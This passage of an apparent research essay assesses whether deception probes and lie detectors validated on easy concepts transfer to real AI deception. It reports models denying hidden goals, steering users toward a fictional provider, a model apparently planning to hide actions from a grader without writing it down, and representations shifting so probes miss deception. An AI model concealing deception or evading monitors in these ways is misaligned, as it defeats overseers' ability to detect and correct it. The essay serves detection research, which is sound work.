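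The probes also worked on agents prompted to carry out a hidden side task. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for one large model caught more of the steps after the side task began than a language model reading the agent's actions did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The innocent steps included earlier ones from the same runs, which contained the same secret instruction, so the probe could not have done this well just by detecting that instruction.

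However, the model organisms had learned to deny their goals to a questioner, not to hide them from a probe. They are a weak test of concealment because their output probabilities revealed deception about as well as the probe did. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

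The reply also assumes that the model represents the truth when it lies. One of the organisms steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected its false denials to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. For the same denials to free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a strict threshold the probe caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character with free users, and that this character in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, developers who question a model in one role could miss what it does in another, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

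*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a "liar" version of the small model Mistral 7B, which knows it is being deceptive, with a "fanatic" version, which believes its own justifications for hostile behaviour. A probe for harmful intent could distinguish the liar from an ordinary model, but not the fanatic from an ordinary model. The result was similar in Gemma 3 4B. Under the definitions used here, the fanatic isn't lying, so a lie detector should not flag it. But the evidence for its sincerity comes partly from a second probe, so it could also be a liar whose deception neither probe detected.

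### Early signs of robustness

FAR.AI's team expects models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to have more trouble hiding deception from probes than from monitors that read text. One reason is that models struggle to learn entirely new representations late in training, and suppressing existing ones tends to make them less capable. The other is that training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. The team reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in its own experiments.

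*The Obfuscation Atlas*, FAR.AI's study of this question, reports more mixed results. Some training conditions produced honest models, but representations could shift so that a probe no longer detected deception, even when training did not penalise detection. Developers would therefore have to retest a probe after further training, even if that training did not reward hiding. The reported robustness is to training pressure, so it is less reassuring about a model that hides deliberately, which might not need further training to do so.

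Developers can reduce the pressure on models to evade detectors by keeping the detectors out of the reward. Anthropic monitored internal features while training Claude Mythos Preview but never used them as a direct training signal. It sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed. Repeatedly changing the training until the alarms stopped would still select for models that don't set them off, though much more weakly than penalizing every alarm.

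### Deception that is not written down

A model can also conceal deception by not writing down its plan. Smith and colleagues call deception "non-verbal" when it is hard to read from the model's written reasoning. A detector may respond only to a written plan, so one that works on models that state their intent may not work on non-verbal deception. Researchers would need to test these cases separately.

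Models have become better at unwritten reasoning since 2025. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was substantially better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, before writing anything, and concluded that unwritten strategic thinking had become more plausible. In one training episode, internal evidence suggested that the model was working out how to keep a grader from noticing some of its actions, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 also didn't always write down its reasoning about being graded.

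Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for such thoughts. One copy of a model translates an activation into words, another tries to rebuild the activation from those words, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations.

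The method also helped an automated auditor work out the hidden motivation of a model trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's translations and less than 3% of the time without them. The translations can therefore sometimes reveal information the model did not write down, but the auditor still failed in most cases. The translations can also be wrong. Researchers can check an invented detail against the transcript, but they can't check a claim about the model's thinking that way.

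*Telling FIBS* provides some evidence that probes can detect unwritten deception, because its probes worked with the reasoning removed. But for the hidden goals, the researchers had kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the written reasoning, so the model had written out its plan even though the plan was removed from the probe's input. Their test on political censorship avoids this problem. Models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a model without the same censorship judged which answers were false. The probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Some of these falsehoods may be trained habits, however, so the result is better evidence about unwritten lies than about unwritten strategy.

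### Giving an easy concept something to hide

A test on a simple concept can address concealment only if the model benefits when the concept goes undetected. Researchers could reward a colour network for reproducing red accurately and penalise it whenever a probe detects red in its activations. If the network discarded the information about red to avoid the penalty, it would lose accuracy, so its output would show whether it still had the information even when the probe didn't detect it. A second network, trained for just as long without the penalty, would show how much of any decline in the probe's accuracy would have happened anyway.

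In a language model, the test should also include cases where the written reasoning does not reveal the concept being tested. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that an easy concept can provide such cases. The researchers trained models to add type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles, more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0% more in tests, and another 65.3% more. Type hints are easy to count, so the researchers could measure the behaviour without relying on what the models wrote about it.

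A test of deliberate hiding would need a model that has been told about the detector and has an incentive to evade it. Anthropic already runs an experiment that could be adapted for this. It gives a model a password, tells the model never to reveal it, even in its reasoning, and has an investigator try to extract it. No model kept the password especially well over long conversations. The experiment currently measures only what the model writes, but researchers could add a probe for the password, which is as easy to label as the color red, and tell some models that the probe is there. If the probe did worse on those models, that would be evidence that they could hide an easy concept on purpose. If it did equally well, they might still be able to hide something they had a stronger incentive to conceal.

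## Which properties would make an easy concept predictive

How well success on an easy concept predicts success on deception depends largely on how often methods that fail on deception pass on the easy concept anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers have 100 methods for detecting deception and 20 of them would work, but nobody knows which. The researchers first test every method on the concept red. Because red is easy, 19 of the 20 good methods pass (95%), but so do 72 of the 80 bad ones (90%). Of the 91 methods that pass, 19 would work on deception, so a pass raises the probability that a method works from 0.20 to only 0.21.

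Now suppose the concept is more demanding, so that 19 of the good methods pass but only 30% of the bad ones (24) do. A pass then raises the probability that a method is good to 19/43, or 0.44.

The probability that a method works on deception falls to 0.11 if it fails on red (1 of the 9 methods that fail) and to 0.02 if it fails on the more demanding concept (1 of 57). Testing on red first is therefore an easy way to discard some broken methods, but it would catch only 8 of the 80.

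An easy concept is informative when methods that fail on deception also tend to fail on it. Raising the pass rate of the methods that work on deception makes little difference. Even if all 20 of them passed on red, the probability that a method that passes on red also works on deception would rise only to 0.22.

Drug developers have a similar problem because they test compounds in cells and animals before testing them in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) multiplies the odds of success at each stage by the share of good candidates that pass, divided by the share of bad ones that pass. For interpretability methods, this ratio is 1.06 when the concept is red and 3.2 when it is the more demanding one. Even if the results were independent, passing on ten concepts like red would raise the probability of success to only 0.30, less than one pass on the more demanding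 concept would.

In their model, when good candidates were rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and clinical outcomes could offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the efficiency of testing. This weakens the argument that colours are useful because experiments with them need few resources. In the example, red would also fail the test for a good proxy task that Google DeepMind's team sets in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, because a method's success on red barely raises confidence that it will succeed on deception.

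### Six properties and how to measure them

A bad method passes on an easy concept when the concept lacks whatever makes the method fail on deception. Suppose a share s of bad methods fail for reasons that also apply to the easy concept, and the rest pass 90% of the time, as they do on red. Then the share of bad methods that pass is 0.90 × (1 − s). To bring this down to 0.30, s has to be two-thirds. The known ways detectors fail suggest six properties to look for.

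The first property is overlap between the model's representations of the easy concept and of deception. Researchers can measure this with the Mahalanobis cosine, using lies with verified labels in place of strategic deception. They can also adapt the erasure test that Ying and colleagues used, by erasing the easy concept, retraining the probes, and checking whether they still transfer between kinds of lie. If they don't, the easy concept's representation included some of what those lies have in common.

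Second, the label should depend on what the model believes as well as on the input. Researchers can measure this by changing the model's belief while keeping the sentence the same. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, training on invented documents taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the trained model says 450°F, it may be sincere, but the original model would be lying if it said the same, so a lie detector should flag only the original.

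That technique requires a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by training a single model on documents about roughly 10,000 invented facts, with each document's fact in a tagged section of the prompt. When they put a new fact in that section, the model acted on it without citing the prompt 86% of the time, far more often than before training. Words such as "false" came up in its activations no more often than when it recalled true facts. Researchers could therefore switch many beliefs on and off by editing the tagged section. Because this also changes the input, they would need a control in which the section contains an irrelevant fact.

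A model may act on an implanted belief in one setting and reject it in another, so researchers should check each belief in the setting where they test the detector. One model in *Believe It or Not* had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The third property is variation across contexts. A fair test leaves whole contexts out of training, not just individual examples, and reports the worst result as well as the average. These contexts should look different from the training data, since fine-tuned lie detectors transferred mainly between conversations that looked alike.

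Fourth, researchers should be able to separate the concept from its wording. They can give positive and negative examples the same reply and check how well a text-only classifier can tell them apart. The test should also include paraphrases, because *The Geometry of Lies* leaves open whether anyone can build a knowledge direction that still transfers when the wording changes.

Fifth, the training labels should be no better than the labels researchers would have for deception. Researchers can audit deception datasets to find how many labels are wrong and on which examples, then introduce similar errors into the easy concept's labels. Because the concept is easy, they can still score the method on clean labels. Fraser and Wielopolski used sparse, noisy labels for red, but random errors are easier to average out than systematic ones. Researchers could imitate the lies that fool labellers by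 not labelling the reds that people find hardest to recognise, such as very dark ones.

The last property is an incentive to hide. Researchers can measure its effect by comparing models trained with and without a penalty for detection.

### Six candidates compared

The scores below are rough judgements based on how researchers usually test each concept. For overlap, the comparison is with lies in general.

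| Concept | Overlaps with deception | Depends on belief | Varies with context | Same reply can have either label | Labels as poor as deception's | Incentive to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | no | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Truth of simple facts | partly | partly | yes | no | no | no |
| Refusal | unclear | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Sycophancy | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
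| Denial of known answers | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Instructed lying | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | no |

Red partly meets the context criterion because Fraser's small model represented the same colour differently in two notations. Simple facts meet it better because researchers can combine them with any instruction, role or format. But simple facts only partly meet the belief criterion, because their labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it.

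Refusal is less like deception than it may seem. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the prompt alone determines the label, much as the input determines whether a colour is red.

Cases where a model claims not to know an answer it knows are the best test of whether a method relies on wording, because the lie and an honest answer can use the same words. Instructed lying has the best evidence of overlap with deception, since probes trained on it transferred well to uninstructed lies in one large model. However, a probe may detect the instruction to lie in the prompt instead of the lie itself.

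None of the six gives a model an incentive to hide the concept from a detector, but researchers could add that incentive to any of them. In that respect, a colour network that loses reward whenever a probe detects red would be a better test than ordinary sycophancy.

### Sycophancy as the next target

*SCA2* names sycophancy as a likely later target. Sycophancy scores well in the table, but the scores apply only to cases where the model agrees with a claim it knows to be false.

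*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. Genuine agreement is when the user says 6 and the model agrees. Sycophantic praise is when the model tells the user "You are brilliant", whatever answer follows. The test used only sums and simple facts that the model got right when nobody had suggested an answer, which makes it more likely that a wrong answer reflects deference rather than ignorance.

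In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, although they moved somewhat closer again in later layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout the model. A method's performance on praise might therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on sycophantic agreement.

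The answer is always false in sycophantic agreement and always true in genuine agreement, so the difference between the directions might only reflect whether the answer is true. The steering results make this less likely. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones. A direction for false answers in general would probably have made the model reject true claims too.

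The most easily recognised kind of sycophancy may be the least useful for predicting whether a method transfers to deception. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites research in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. Telling a user that they are brilliant need not contradict anything the model believes. Praising a piece of work is closer to lying if the model rates the same work as poor when asked neutrally for its opinion.

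Agreement on matters of taste has the same weakness. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama-3-8B that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, the opposite. On seven of 25 topics, most of them matters of taste, the model usually agreed with both views when asked to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. Its average agreement was 93% with that prompt, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. The model was therefore very sensitive to context, but it may have had no opinion about cats and dogs to misrepresent.

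Buchan then tried to reduce sycophancy by steering along the difference between the mean activations for disagreement and agreement. This cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. With the neutral prompt, weaker steering reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%. Ying and colleagues found a related side effect when they steered a model on factual questions: their sycophancy direction did more damage than the general truth direction.

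Vennemeyer's steering was much more selective than Buchan's, possibly because of the examples used to compute the directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among the negative examples, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement. The choice of layer may also have mattered, because Buchan steered at layer 8, and genuine and sycophantic agreement were still almost indistinguishable in the early layers of Vennemeyer's models. If the choice of examples explains the difference, then the honest examples used to compute a deception direction should resemble the lies in every respect except honesty.

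The best version of sycophancy for Fraser's programme would be agreement with claims the model knows are false, with genuine agreement as the control. However, a detector could still pass this test by checking whether the claims are true, without tracking what the model believes. Implanting false beliefs could remove this shortcut. Suppose a model has been trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and a user says the temperature is 350°F. If the model agrees without changing its belief, it is being sycophantic even though its statement is true. A detector that tracks the model's belief should catch this, but one that only checks facts would miss it.

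Even then, Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception. It could be a habit that a friendly prompt triggers.

### Passing for the wrong reason

An easy concept can mislead researchers even when the labels are perfect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (*Probing the Probes*, 2025) studied 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, in a network that classifies images. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to recognise those mistakes. The training images for the second horse probe, for example, contained no horses.

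On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary and second probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy came from features that merely accompany the object.

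This may overstate the problem somewhat. The first probe was trained on horses and used to select images for the second, so some information about horses could have reached the second probe. The selected images might include animals with similar bodies, which share features with horses. But the result shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept itself.

Researchers could run the same check on lie detectors by collecting honest answers that a detector wrongly flags, training a second detector on them, and testing it on lies. If the second detector did almost as well as the first, the first was probably relying on something other than dishonesty. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose testing whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the object. That test has no obvious equivalent for deception, because nobody can mark the part of a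 sentence that makes it a lie.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar problem with steering. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then used sparse autoencoders to look for features matching each concept in two language models. The concepts looked well separated by the usual measures, since most features responded to only one of them.

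The steering results were different. Mueller and colleagues strengthened the best feature for each concept and used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on all four concepts. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so in every case the unintended effects together were larger on average than the intended one. A few features were much more selective than the average, so an experiment on a single well-chosen concept could have made steering look more selective than it usually was.

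They also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interact, yet each still changed several concepts. Showing that two directions operate independently therefore doesn't show that removing one is safe. Fraser and Wielopolski avoided this mistake with red by checking the damage to every other colour. A test on a language model would need a similar list of abilities that should survive, written before the intervention.

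### A ladder of concepts

Red and deception differ in all six properties, so a method that works on one and fails on the other leaves researchers guessing about the cause. A ladder of concepts that changes one property at a time would narrow it down. All of the steps could use the same language model and the same set of facts:

1. The model states true and false facts, and the label is whether the statement is true.
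2. The statements stay the same, but the model's beliefs vary. The label is now whether the model believes what it states.
3. The model has different reasons to say something it disbelieves, such as an order, a role, a user's opinion or a reward. Researchers leave out one reason at a time during training.
4. Every reply has the same wording, such as a denial of knowledge.
5. The training labels contain the kinds of error that audits find in deception datasets, while the test labels stay clean.
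6. Training penalises the model when a probe detects a lie, with an unpenalised model as the control.

Each step keeps the earlier changes. If a method passes the third step but fails the fourth, it was probably relying on wording. The order could affect the results, so researchers should also try some of the changes separately. Overlap with deception is not on the list because researchers can't set it directly, but they can measure it at every step. The final test would use verified lies that nobody instructed the model to tell. Varying what the listener knows would help distinguish strategy from habit.

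Researchers should predict each method's score before they run the next step, because it is easy to explain a score after seeing it. Buchan did this on a small scale. He measured sycophancy on each topic as the lower of the model's two agreement rates, and used it to predict how strongly steering would affect 12 new topics. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.84. For the ladder, the predictions should use only information that would also be available for real deception, which excludes any measure that needs a working deception probe.

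Blinding would help too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. Similarly, one team could build each step of the ladder while another made the predictions and ran the detectors.

The set of methods should include some that are expected to fail, such as a classifier that sees only the text, a random direction, and a probe trained on another probe's mistakes. If these pass a step, the step is too easy to be informative. With enough methods, researchers could replace the invented figures of 0.90 and 0.30 with estimates, by counting how many of the methods that fail the final test passed each earlier step. Collecting enough methods is feasible, since Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of one kind of probe. However, versions of one probe may all fail for the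 same reason.

It would be a mistake to judge each step only by how well it predicts the next. Scannell and Bosley warn that an early drug test can agree well with the following stage and still be useless for predicting whether a drug will eventually win approval. If a is the correlation between methods' scores on red and on sycophancy, and b is the correlation between their scores on sycophancy and on deception, the correlation between red and deception can be as low as

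ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.7, this is 0.49 − 0.51, or slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore compare the scores at every step directly with those on the final test. If the ranking of methods on simple facts matched the final ranking, researchers could do most of their development on simple facts. If the rankings matched only once beliefs varied, they would have good reason to start at the second step and leave out colours.
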